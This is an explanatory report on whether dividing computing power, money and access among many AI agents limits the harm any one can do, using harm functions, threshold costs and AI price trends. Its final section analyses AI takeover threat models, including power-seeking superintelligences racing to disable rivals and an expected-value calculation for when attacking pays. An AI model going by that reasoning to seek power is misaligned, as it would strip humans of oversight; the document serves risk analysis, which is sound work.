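# Does dividing power among many AI agents limit the harm any one of them can do?

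## What is the claim, and what would make it true?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues goals by taking actions over many steps with little human direction. It may write and run software, send messages, spend money or call on other agents for help. In *How to Count AIs*, a law article on who should answer for the damage agents do, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect millions of them to spread through the economy very soon. One reassuring view is that if a great many agents divide the world's computing power, money and access among them, each will hold too little to cause a catastrophe, whatever its goals. The opposing view is that, with some technologies, even a tiny share is enough to cause global harm.

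Suppose a bakery owner sets up an agent to order flour, pay suppliers and print bread labels. The owner is the agent's *operator*, the person or organisation that commands one or more agents. The agent has a rented server, a budget of 2,000 dollars a month and the passwords to two suppliers' ordering systems. Its *share* is the fraction of the world's resources it holds, which is minute. Its *destructive reach* is the greatest harm it could cause with what it has or can obtain. It could waste the budget, or leave an allergen off the labels and put a few dozen customers in hospital. If every bakery in the country ran its own agent, the result would be *fragmentation*, the division of computing power, money and access among many agents that do not act as one.

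In these definitions, the words "can obtain" mean that an agent's reach may exceed what its budget suggests. If the supplier's password also opened the accounts of every other shop the supplier serves, the bakery's agent would have a far longer reach than 2,000 dollars could buy. The words "act as one" determine how to count agents. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection and brings in several other companies' models, after which nobody can say how many actors were involved. They propose defining each agent by a stable, coherent set of goals. By that standard, a thousand copies working towards one goal are a single agent, and its share is the sum of what the copies hold. The number of running programs is therefore a poor measure of how fragmented the world is.

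Reach is also a ceiling. It describes an attack that succeeds, and leaves open how often other people or agents would prevent it.

### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Causing harm takes resources.
2. Under fragmentation, each agent has only a small share and cannot obtain a large one.
3. Global harm takes a large share.
4. Therefore no single agent can cause global harm.

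This report uses "global harm" to mean on the order of several million deaths, or severe disruption of the world's social and political order, a definition taken from Chin (2025), *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*.

If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows. Few people would dispute the first. Arbel and colleagues defend a similar claim, the "resource constraint thesis", which holds that whatever an agent's goal, it needs money, energy, and above all computing power, because an AI cannot run without computing power. Their interest is in law, since an agent with assets to lose has a reason to obey it. But the first premise establishes only that doing harm takes some resources, not how many.

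The second premise can fail if an agent trades, steals or persuades its way to a larger share, or if several agents merge. Even if it holds, it gives no protection without the third. Suppose an agent has a millionth of the world's resources. It would have far too little to cause global harm if doing so took at least a thousandth of those resources, but if a billionth were enough, it would have a thousand times what it needed. The world economy produces somewhat more than 100 trillion dollars a year, and a billionth of that is a little over 100,000 dollars, which many small firms could raise.

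Let *s* be the largest share of power that any agent has or can obtain, and let *c* be the smallest share with which an agent could cause global harm by any route. The claim is true if and only if *s* < *c*.

The claim is more demanding than it sounds because *s* is a maximum and *c* is a minimum. If one of a million agents holds a third of everything, *s* is very large even though the average share is tiny. Similarly, a single route to global harm that takes few resources is enough to make *c* low, even if most routes take far more. Conquest by a conventional army, for example, needs soldiers, fuel and factories on a scale that only large states can supply. The possibility of a route that needs much less is a large part of the case for the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely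 unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

### Reach, total harm and the chance of an attack

The claim is about how much harm any one agent can do. People discussing a world with many agents can easily shift from this to the total harm all agents do, or to the chance that some agent attacks. Dividing power affects each of these differently.

Suppose a million small agents each cause 1,000 dollars of damage a year, and none of them could do worse. Together they cause a billion dollars of damage a year, but the reach of any one agent is still 1,000 dollars. Agents can also cause harm together without any of them attacking. If thousands of bakery agents reacted to the same rumour by ordering a year's flour on the same morning, they might empty the shops of bread, and no single agent would have caused the shortage. Chin treats such cases as a separate class of risk, in which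 the harm comes from the interaction between several parties and nobody can trace it to one of them. Such a disaster could be very bad, and the claim about reach could still be true.

The chance of an attack depends on the number of agents. If each of *N* agents has the same small probability *p* of attempting an attack in a given year, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of them tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one in a million, ten agents give a yearly chance of about 0.001 per cent, and a million agents give about 63 per cent. Real agents are not independent, since many run on copies of the same model and may share its faults. For a given *p*, this lowers the chance of any attack in a given year, but attacks may then come in large numbers at once.

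Splitting a fixed stock of resources among more agents makes each share smaller but increases the number of possible attackers. If causing global harm takes a large share, the division is worthwhile, because attacks may be frequent but will stay small. If it takes only a small share, each additional agent with enough resources to cause global harm adds another chance of catastrophe, so the division puts people at greater risk. Which case applies depends on the third premise.

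### What people can divide and what they can copy

It makes sense to talk about shares of something only if it can run out. While one baker's loaves fill an oven, nobody else can bake in it, but the baker can give the recipe to a thousand competitors and still have all of it.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts computing power with data and algorithms. Only one actor can use a given amount of computing power at a time, and whoever has the chip can shut everyone else out by unplugging it. The owner of data or algorithms can keep them secret for a time, but their use is difficult to control once they are published. The paper gives the example of the United States government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, calls software and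 knowledge of algorithms non-rival goods, the economic term for goods that one person can use without leaving less for others.

Money and laboratory equipment are like the oven. So, more or less, are permissions. An administrator can grant one agent access to a system and refuse it to another, although anyone who sees the password can copy it. Model weights, the numbers that a developer produces through training and that make up the working model, are like the recipe. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, pointed out in a July 2026 statement that these open-weights models cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them, and that nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released.

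If the world were divided equally among a million agents, each would therefore have a millionth of the chips but all the published knowledge. Fragmentation can limit how much harm an agent does only to the extent that the harm depends on scarce resources. Knowledge can also replace equipment. If someone publishes a method that needs only a tenth of the equipment for the same job, the smallest sufficient share *c* falls for every agent, even though no agent's share has grown.

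### The "Dr. Evil" question

The argument entered the public debate about AI with the founding of OpenAI in December 2015. *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (2015), the journalist Steven Levy's interview with two of the founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, appeared on the day of the announcement. It reported that the new non-profit promised to publish its results and charge no royalties on its patents. Musk told Levy that many AIs were probably better than a few. Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil, the film villain, and used its work. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the answer at length that month in a critical reply, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Altman compared the situation to human society, where most people are good and their collective force contains the bad ones. He thought it likely that "many, many AIs, will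 work to stop the occasional bad actors". He feared a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

Altman's reply is an argument about defence. He accepts that Dr. Evil's AI may be dangerous and relies on the other AIs to hold it in check. The claim that each agent is too weak to do great harm is different, because it needs no defenders. An agent that can at worst spoil a batch of bread is no threat to the world even if nobody is watching it, whereas one with the means to start a pandemic has global reach even if defenders would stop it nine times out of ten. Whether defenders can be relied on to win depends on the speed and cost of attack and defence, which the size of an agent's share does not determine. Altman's remark about the single all-powerful AI gives a reason to fear concentration, but it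 does not show that dispersal is safe.

Alexander's reply opens with a parable that addresses the third premise. In the 1920s, a group of elites foresees the atomic bomb and fears that whichever country controls the uranium will rule the world. Their physicists then find a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone who understands the principles can build from the parts of a Model T engine. A mistake in building it usually destroys the hemisphere. The elites declare that they have defeated monopoly and mail the instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. Dividing up the uranium would have protected people only while the bomb required it. Careless builders are enough to cause the disaster, even if nobody is malicious.

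The rest of the essay depends on narrower assumptions. Alexander imagines a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who does not bother. If Dr. Good publishes each discovery, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the machine on first. This is disastrous if AI goes from feeble to superhuman within weeks (a "hard takeoff") and is hard to control. Alexander grants that if progress is slow and control is easy, many AIs of roughly equal strength would probably exist, and OpenAI's approach would make the most sense.

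Even Dr. Amoral, however, runs the plans on a supercomputer. Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, noted this in January 2016, after Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, had sent Musk the essay. Sutskever described the danger in an email as an unscrupulous person "with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". He concluded that OpenAI should share less of its science as it came closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. The email is in the court record of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and is reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). But if the danger requires overwhelming hardware, dividing up the hardware also protects against it. Bill Hibbard's reply to Alexander, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that early human-level systems would consume so many resources that their owners could hardly hide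 them, and governments could find and stop them.

OpenAI (2024), in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, says it realised in early 2017 that building human-level AI would take vast computing power and billions of dollars a year. Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) takes back part of the old objection, which had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone holding them could become a leading laboratory. In practice, people who download a model can use it but cannot improve on it as its makers can. This supports the resource argument, but it bears mostly on who can build the next model. Misusing a finished model takes only enough computing power to run it, plus whatever else the particular harm requires, and Alexander now finds misuse by humans the more troubling risk of open weights.

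The current case for spreading AI widely still relies on defence. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies, argues that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. Anthropic, in its statement, doubts that wide access must favour defenders, and says that in biology it may well favour attackers. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman still prefers power in many hands, but he is more guarded than before. He accepts that very capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen, calls for society-wide defences, and can imagine periods when OpenAI gives up some of its users' freedom in exchange for resilience. He would have no reason to consider that exchange if he expected every user to be too weak to do great harm.

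## How does the harm one agent can do depend on its share of resources?

If *N* agents hold equal shares of all the resources they could use for harm, worth *R* dollars in total, each has *r* = *R*/*N*. The *harm function*, *h*(*r*), is the amount of harm an agent with resources *r* can do. For a fixed *R*, increasing *N* always reduces *r*, but how much *h*(*r*) falls depends on the shape of the function.

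An invented example shows how much the shape of the function matters. Suppose *R* is 1 billion dollars, and one agent holding all of it could do 10 billion dollars of damage. If 100 agents split the money equally instead, each has 10 million dollars. The table gives the outcome for three smooth functions and for a catastrophe with a *threshold cost* *c*, the smallest amount of resources an agent needs to cause it. Here *c* is a sum of money, so *c*/*R* is the smallest sufficient share.

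| How harm depends on resources | Reach of each of the 100 agents (dollars) | Sum over all 100 (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to *r* | 100 million | 10 billion |
| Grows with the square root of *r* | 1 billion | 100 billion |
| Grows with the square of *r* | 1 million | 100 million |
| Threshold cost above 10 million | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold cost of 10 million or less | 10 billion | up to 1 trillion, if the harm is repeatable |

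### Four harm functions

An AI agent that runs a bakery and leaves an allergen off its labels does harm roughly in proportion to its resources, since twice the flour makes twice as many mislabelled loaves. Dividing those resources among 100 agents that do the same cuts the harm each one can do to about a hundredth. The total harm stays about the same, because 100 small bakeries can sell as many mislabelled loaves as one large one.

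Harm often grows more slowly than resources. A fraudster, for example, approaches the most trusting people first, so each further dollar is spent on someone harder to fool. If harm grows with the square root of resources, splitting one fraudster's money equally among 100 agents reduces the harm each can do only 10-fold. Their total harm rises 10-fold because each agent starts with easy victims. This total is an overestimate if the agents target the same people, who can lose their savings only once.

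Other harms grow faster than an agent's resources. Suppose an agent hoards flour to push up the price, then sells the hoard. With twice the money, it can raise the price about twice as far and collect the increase on twice as many sacks, so bakers overpay it by four times as much. When harm grows with the square of resources in this way, dividing the money among 100 agents cuts the harm each can do 10,000-fold and their total harm 100-fold. But these agents also gain the most from pooling their money, which would restore the full 10 billion dollars of damage.

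All three functions have the form *h*(*r*) = *k* × *r*^*a*, where *k* is a constant and *a* is 1 for proportional harm, ½ for the square root and 2 for the square. Splitting resources equally among *N* agents divides the harm each can do by *N*^*a* and multiplies the total harm they can do by *N*^(1 − *a*), so the total rises when *a* is below 1.

With a threshold, by contrast, an agent that has half of what a catastrophe requires may do no harm at all. If *c* is 20 million dollars, none of the 100 agents can cause the catastrophe. If it is 5 million, each of them can cause all of it, so there are 100 possible sources instead of one. Above the threshold, the function behaves as though *a* were 0, because having more or less money doesn't change the harm.

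The number of agents needed to limit harm depends on how harm grows with resources. Suppose that a single agent with all the resources could kill a billion people, and the aim is to ensure that no agent can kill more than a million, which is below the several million deaths that count as global harm. If harm grows with the square of resources, dividing them equally among 32 agents is enough. If harm is proportional to resources, it takes 1,000 agents, and if harm grows with the square root, it takes a million. For a catastrophe that requires a threshold amount of resources, the number of agents must exceed *R*/*c*, where *R* is the total resources and *c* is the threshold, however many people the catastrophe would kill.

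### A little division can be worse than none

The ratio *R*/*c* is also the largest number of agents that could have enough money for the catastrophe at the same time. With *R* at 1 billion dollars and *c* at 10 million, it is 100. Suppose each agent that can afford the catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of attempting it in a given year, independently of the others. The yearly chance of at least one attempt is then 1 per cent if one agent has all the money, and about 63 per cent if 100 agents share it equally. If 101 agents share it equally, each has about 9.9 million dollars, so none can afford the catastrophe and the chance drops to zero.

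Real thresholds are not that sharp, partly because an agent with 9.9 million dollars might borrow the rest. But dividing resources among more agents can make catastrophe steadily more likely before making it impossible, so a society that stops partway may be worse off than if it had left everything with one agent.

A fall in *c* can also leave more agents with enough resources to do serious harm. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) makes this argument about fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished AI model to a new purpose. According to the paper, cheaper fine-tuning should on balance lead more actors to attempt serious harm, though not every actor who could. The paper adds that lower costs may also help states and others to monitor attackers or improve defences, so total harm might fall even if attacks become more frequent.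 Good defences raise *c* in the harm function, because the attacker has to spend more to get past them.

### The largest share sets the limit

So far every agent has had the same amount. Real holdings are unequal, so the largest one has to stay below the threshold cost *c*. If 1,000 agents share 1 billion dollars and *c* is still 10 million, the average agent has only a tenth of *c*, but an agent that holds 200 million has twenty times *c*.

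The same problem arises when inequality is smoother. Suppose the second-largest agent holds half as much as the largest, the third-largest a third as much, and so on, a pattern that city sizes roughly follow in many countries. The largest of the 1,000 agents then has about 134 million dollars, and 13 agents have at least 10 million. Raising the number of agents a thousandfold, to a million, with the same total and the same pattern, only roughly halves the largest holding, to about 69 million.

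The research organisation Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. At least one of the five must therefore have owned more than 14 per cent.

However, no single AI agent controls all of a company's chips, and the companies that own chips are not always the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies, while Google rents much of its own to other firms or uses it for work outside its AI laboratory. The harm an agent can do depends on the computing power it can direct, including what it can rent. Copies working towards one goal count as a single agent, so a company's million chips may amount to a million small shares or one very large one, depending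 on what they run.

### When AI gets cheaper

In the earlier example, 1,000 equal agents have 1 million dollars each and causing the catastrophe costs at least 10 million, so no single agent can cause it. How long that remains true depends on how fast the threshold cost *c* falls.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of falling training costs. As a dollar buys more computing power and training methods use that power better, the cost of training an AI model to a given performance falls and more people can afford it, which they call the access effect. In their example, training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021. The same improvements also increase the performance that any given budget buys, which they call the performance effect.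 In terms of the harm function, the access effect lowers *c*, and the performance effect can raise *h*(*r*) for an agent whose budget has not changed.

Efficiency gains let every developer get more performance from the same budget (the performance effect), so the largest investors usually reach a new capability first and the others follow. If the cost of reaching that capability falls 13-fold a year, an agent with a hundredth of the largest budget reaches it about 22 months after the richest agent. If the cost falls fivefold a year, the gap is nearly three years. Pilz and colleagues argue that society's ability to limit the harm depends on this period, in which a few large developers know of a dangerous capability but most people cannot yet reproduce it. The delay applies to agents that train their own models, and it can disappear if a developer publishes a finished model.

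The 13-fold figure comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five standard tests of AI systems, in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Across the five tests, the price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

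If all of *c* fell at that rate, it would be 10 million × 13^(−*t*) dollars after *t* years. It would reach 1 million dollars when 13^*t* = 10, after about 0.9 years, or 11 months. Each of the 1,000 agents would then have enough without having become richer.

But Roodman and Bye measured the cost of benchmark scores, not the cost of doing harm. Someone who can get a chemistry question answered for less still pays the same price for equipment and has to wait for it to be delivered. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy even for what AI costs in the market. The price of a given score also fell at different rates, 7- to 10-fold a year for game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. It fell much faster when the score was first reached than it did two years later.

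Other researchers find slower falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates what each AI model cost to complete a benchmark by multiplying the price of text by the amount the model used. Among models that offered the best performance at their price, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index like those that statistical agencies use for computers. It tracks the list price per token, the small unit of text by which AI companies charge, while holding the quality of the model constant. That price fell by about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a wide margin of error. The table shows how long the threshold cost would take to fall from 10 million dollars to 1 million at each rate.

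| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score | 13-fold | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given benchmark score among the best-value models | 5- to 10-fold | 12 to 17 months |
| Zhu | List price per token at constant quality | 1.7-fold | 4½ years |

Much of the difference between 11 months and 4½ years comes from what the researchers chose to track. As Zhu points out, studies that track the cheapest model at a fixed level of performance measure the frontier of efficiency, whereas a price index must cover models of every quality. An agent trying to cross a threshold needs only the cheapest model that is good enough, so the frontier is the better guide to *c*. A price per token also doesn't account for how many tokens a task uses. Zhu could not establish that the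 price of a completed task had fallen at all, but the data covered too few of the cheapest models to test the 13-fold estimate.

Zhu's index gives two more reasons to doubt smooth projections. Half of its total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when new models went on sale, and it did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. A threshold could therefore hold for a year and then fail within a week. Zhu also found that, of the nine benchmarks to which one of the checks could be applied, six showed a pattern consistent with models having seen the test questions in training. Where that happened, a cheap model's high score may overstate its ability.

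The newest capabilities are expensive at first. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the most capable models on benchmarks has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models are bigger and reason for longer. They cite OpenAI, which spent about $3,000 per task to run one model on a set of visual puzzles. If a catastrophe requires abilities that only the best models have, agents with few resources cannot afford them at first. This protection is temporary unless some other part of the cost stays high.

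### Costs that cheaper AI does not remove

Suppose that 2 million of the 10 million dollars goes on physical material whose price does not fall, and only the other 8 million pays for work that AI can do. After *t* years, the threshold cost in millions of dollars is

*c*(*t*) = 2 + 8 × 13^(−*t*).

The cost drops to about 2.6 million after one year and 2.05 million after two. Four fifths of the original cost almost disappears, but the other fifth keeps the total above 1 million, so none of the 1,000 agents can ever afford the catastrophe.

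According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), recent research suggests that AI is lowering the knowledge barrier to catastrophic terrorism. But lack of knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle, and the paper argues that whether more attacks succeed depends on whether the material and organisational barriers prove as easy to lower. It also counts lack of desire as a barrier, since groups that rely on local people for recruits and money risk losing their support by killing indiscriminately. In the harm function, material and organisation are part of *c*, while desire affects the chance that an agent with enough resources makes an attempt.

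But "never" depends on several assumptions, including that nobody has more than 1 million dollars. An agent with 3 million would have enough in under 10 months, so even a firm physical cost does not stop the richest agents if they can already pay it.

The calculation also assumes that the physical price stays fixed. Physical goods and laboratory services do get cheaper, though more slowly than AI. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of AI has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. If the 2 million dollars of material became 20 per cent cheaper every year, the threshold cost would fall to 1 million dollars in a little over three years.

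The agents might also find a method that needs less material. If it needed only 500,000 dollars of material and the same amount of AI work, they would have enough in 13 months. This may be the weakest point in the physical barrier, because finding such a method takes research, which AI may make cheaper. A price list for today's method is much better evidence of what that method costs than of what the cheapest possible method would cost.

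### When budgets grow

An agent can also cross the threshold by becoming richer, so when *R* grows, a physical cost that would otherwise block a small agent permanently only delays it. Suppose the physical material still costs 2 million dollars and *R* doubles every year while the number of agents stays at 1,000. Each agent's budget after *t* years is then 2^*t* million dollars, and it exceeds the threshold cost after about 15 months. If *R* grows by 3 per cent a year, which is closer to the pace of an ordinary economy, this takes more than 23 years.

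Computing power is growing much faster than the economy. The total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over the latest year measured, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

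Putting 4.6 into the formula as the growth in every agent's budget would be a mistake, because computing power is only one part of *R* and more of it does not directly buy laboratory material. Some of the growth in computing power also comes from cheaper and better chips, which already help to explain the 13-fold fall in the price of benchmark scores. Counting that improvement as both a larger budget and a lower cost would put the crossing date too early.

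Increasing the number of agents, *N*, reduces each agent's budget, so if *N* rises as fast as *R*, the budget stays the same. To keep every agent below a threshold that falls 13-fold a year, *N* must eventually rise 13-fold a year if *R* is constant, or 26-fold if *R* doubles each year. Starting with budgets tenfold below the threshold only delays when *N* must begin growing this fast.

Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the computing power produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Only agents that pursue separate goals add to *N*, and the estimate doesn't cover how many of these there would be.

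### What places a technology among the four cases

To find out which harm function fits a real technology, one would start by estimating the full cost of the cheapest route to the harm, including equipment, skilled work, access, failed attempts and getting past defences. Counting only the most obvious expense makes *c* too low. Missing a cheaper route makes *c* too high, which is the more dangerous mistake because the harm an agent can do depends on the best route it has.

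If half the project's budget does about half the damage, dividing resources reduces the harm each agent can do in proportion. If half the budget does nothing because the project needs an indivisible piece of equipment, there is a threshold. But an agent may be able to rent the equipment for a day, which lowers the threshold from the purchase price to the rent. Pilz and colleagues note that AI models sometimes improve sharply at a task after a small increase in investment, which would produce a threshold even without indivisible equipment. They add that most such jumps are steep but gradual.

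The effect of extra resources beyond the threshold matters just as much, and it depends on whether the harm spreads by itself. If the damage stops when the attacker's money runs out, its extent still depends partly on how much money the attacker had. But when harm can spread after a single release, as an infectious disease can, an agent with ten times the money may do hardly more damage than one with just enough.

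We also need to know how much of the cost is for work that AI can do, how fast each part is getting cheaper, and whether one part can replace another. We then need to compare the result with the largest budget any agent can assemble.

In practice *c* is likely to be very uncertain, so dividing the money changes the probability that an agent has enough to cause the catastrophe. Suppose the best evidence puts *c* between 100,000 dollars and 100 million, with each of the three tenfold steps in that range equally likely. An agent with 10 million dollars has a two-in-three chance of having enough, and an agent with 1 million has a one-in-three chance. If the whole range fell 13-fold over a year, the smaller agent's chance would rise to about 70 per cent. Dividing the money into ten times as many parts therefore lowers the chance that any agent can cause the catastrophe, but if the smaller budget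 is still enough, ten times as many agents could cause it.

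## Could one agent among many seize power?

Dividing power among many agents should protect people better against a takeover than against any other harm. An agent that wants to rule has to overcome everyone who resists, including the other agents, and then keep the power it seizes. The threshold cost *c* of a takeover therefore rises with the strength of the opposition. Cheaper AI puts other catastrophes within reach of smaller budgets, but a would-be ruler's opponents can buy it too. If 1,000 equal agents all became ten times as capable at once, none would be any closer to ruling the others.

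In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether very powerful AIs would produce a *unipolar* world, with one dominant power, or a *multipolar* world, with several powers, none dominant. They assume that the AIs seek power and can improve themselves until they are superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human. They tentatively think humans would be safer in a multipolar world.

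### Why several might be safer than one

Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of being *aligned*, meaning here that it shares humanity's values. If one of them defeats all the others, humans have a 10 per cent chance of living under an aligned ruler. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and humans will have some powerful advocates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that humans might gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do, even if most of the superintelligences don't care about them. Humans would then be less likely to lose all say over their future.

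A multipolar world is also dangerous because a long war between superintelligences could kill humans as bystanders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if such wars are likely enough, humans might be better off taking the one-time risk of a single ruler.

The thought experiment also assumes that each agent's alignment is independent of the others'. If each agent has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65 per cent with 10 agents (1 − 0.9^10) and more than 99 per cent with 50. But if all 50 are copies of one model and share any fault it has, the chance is still 10 per cent.

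Competition might lower the 10 per cent itself. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of doom once AGI arrives rises.

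### A race between attack and defence

To estimate which kind of world is likelier, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race between two AIs. The first to become capable starts preparing an attack on the second. The second starts preparing a defence as soon as it is capable too. An attack permanently disables a target that has no defence, and a finished defence stops any attack. The outcome depends on three lengths of time: the lag *L* between the two AIs, the time *A* that the attack takes to prepare and carry out, and the time *D* that the defence takes. The first AI wins if

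*A* < *L* + *D*.

If the lag is 15 days, the defence takes 3 and the attack takes 30, the second AI is safe on day 18, with 12 days to spare. If the lag is 60 days and the attack takes 6, the attack finishes 54 days before the second AI starts its defence. Allowing a few days' uncertainty in each number, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the chance of a unipolar outcome at about 0.3 per cent in the first case and close to 100 per cent in the second. They say that someone who expects the lag to last months, an attack to take days and a defence to take half as long as an attack might reasonably put the chance at 92 per cent or more. They argue provisionally that the lag and the defence will each probably take longer than an attack, which would favour the first AI.

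An agent's share of computing power and money affects the inequality only by changing how long each step takes. Having many projects can still change the result. When many projects are at similar stages, the gaps between them are small, so *L* is short. An attacker with many targets has to split its resources among them, which makes *A* longer. It also has to beat every rival. If it has a 92 per cent chance against each one, independently, its chance of beating all of them is about 43 per cent with 10 rivals and under 2 per cent with 50. But if the rivals all rely on the same software and one flaw disables them all, the chance is 92 per cent again.

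An agent that could win might still decide against attacking. Suppose it values ruling alone at 100, living alongside its rivals at 50 and a failed attack at 0. Attacking is then worthwhile on average if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If its rivals would retaliate so harshly that failure is worth −100, it needs a chance above 75 per cent. If a failed attack would leave it no worse off than peace, any chance of success is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making failure worse for the attacker. They also think it helps if agents are unsure who is ahead, because an agent that may be behind has a reason to build a defence first, in case a rival strikes while it is still preparing its own attack.

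The model is better for explaining how a multipolar world might begin than for predicting whether it would last. It covers a single encounter and treats a defence that works once as permanent, whereas real defenders would have to keep up with new attacks for decades. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also doubt that adding more AI projects would make people safer on balance. More projects would make a multipolar outcome more likely, but they would also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AIs, or to find and disable them.

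### Intelligence against a prepared defence

In the model, an attack that comes before the defence is ready always succeeds. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) doubts that superior intelligence and speed would win real wars so easily. Competent opponents avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would often lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was a gamble, because French and British generals could have encircled the attackers if they had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might choose the best gamble available and still lose. On the battlefield, defenders spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time, so attackers suffer heavy losses even on the best route through them.

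Speed has limits too. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and netting. Weisiger expects that no weapon system would survive for long in a war between equal opponents, so an army using AGI would need constant resupply. This matters most for small agents, because an agent with a thousandth of the world's factories could not replace its losses nearly as fast as opponents who had the rest.

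Winning battles would also not be enough to rule. Weisiger points out that the United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the kind of government it wanted.

His argument assumes a competent, prepared defender, and he takes the Iraq War as a warning to militaries that aren't ready for modern battle. His argument is also about states. Nuclear weapons deter a government partly because it has cities to lose, whereas an agent whose copies run on rented servers in 20 countries offers no obvious target for retaliation. But the agent would still need the power stations and chip factories that a nuclear war might destroy.

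Other analysts take technological surprise more seriously. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" able to disable an enemy's command systems and overwhelm its forces. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that nuclear deterrence may not survive a large difference in AI capabilities.

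*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some writers fear AI could locate an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that even a superintelligence would find countermeasures hard to overcome. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing whether it could may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Past wars are fairly good evidence about an AI that plans somewhat better than a general staff, but much weaker evidence about a superintelligence.

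### When a small lead grows

An agent that starts with a small share of resources may end up with a large one. Suppose one of 1,000 equal agents begins to outgrow the rest. If its resources double relative to everyone else's every six months, it will have half of the total after about five years. If they double every month, it will take about ten months.

A head start alone does not have this effect. If every agent's capability grows tenfold a year, one that is six months ahead stays about three times as capable as the next. But if growth speeds up to a thousandfold a year, the same lead makes it about 32 times as capable. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In it, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to a crossover point, after which its own work drives most of its progress, and then only three months to reach strong superintelligence.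 A project with a six-month lead therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before the second project reaches the crossover point.

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, this acceleration makes no difference, because a finished defence works against an attacker of any strength. That is a strong assumption when the weaker side builds the defence. They acknowledge that the result would change if an attack's success depended on how capable the two sides were.

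There are also reasons to expect any one agent's lead to stay small. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) thinks a multipolar outcome is more likely because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware takes time to scale up and the leading developers are closely matched. Rendall and colleagues report another view, that spies would soon copy any advantage. But stolen knowledge does not help a small agent much if it cannot afford the hardware to use it.

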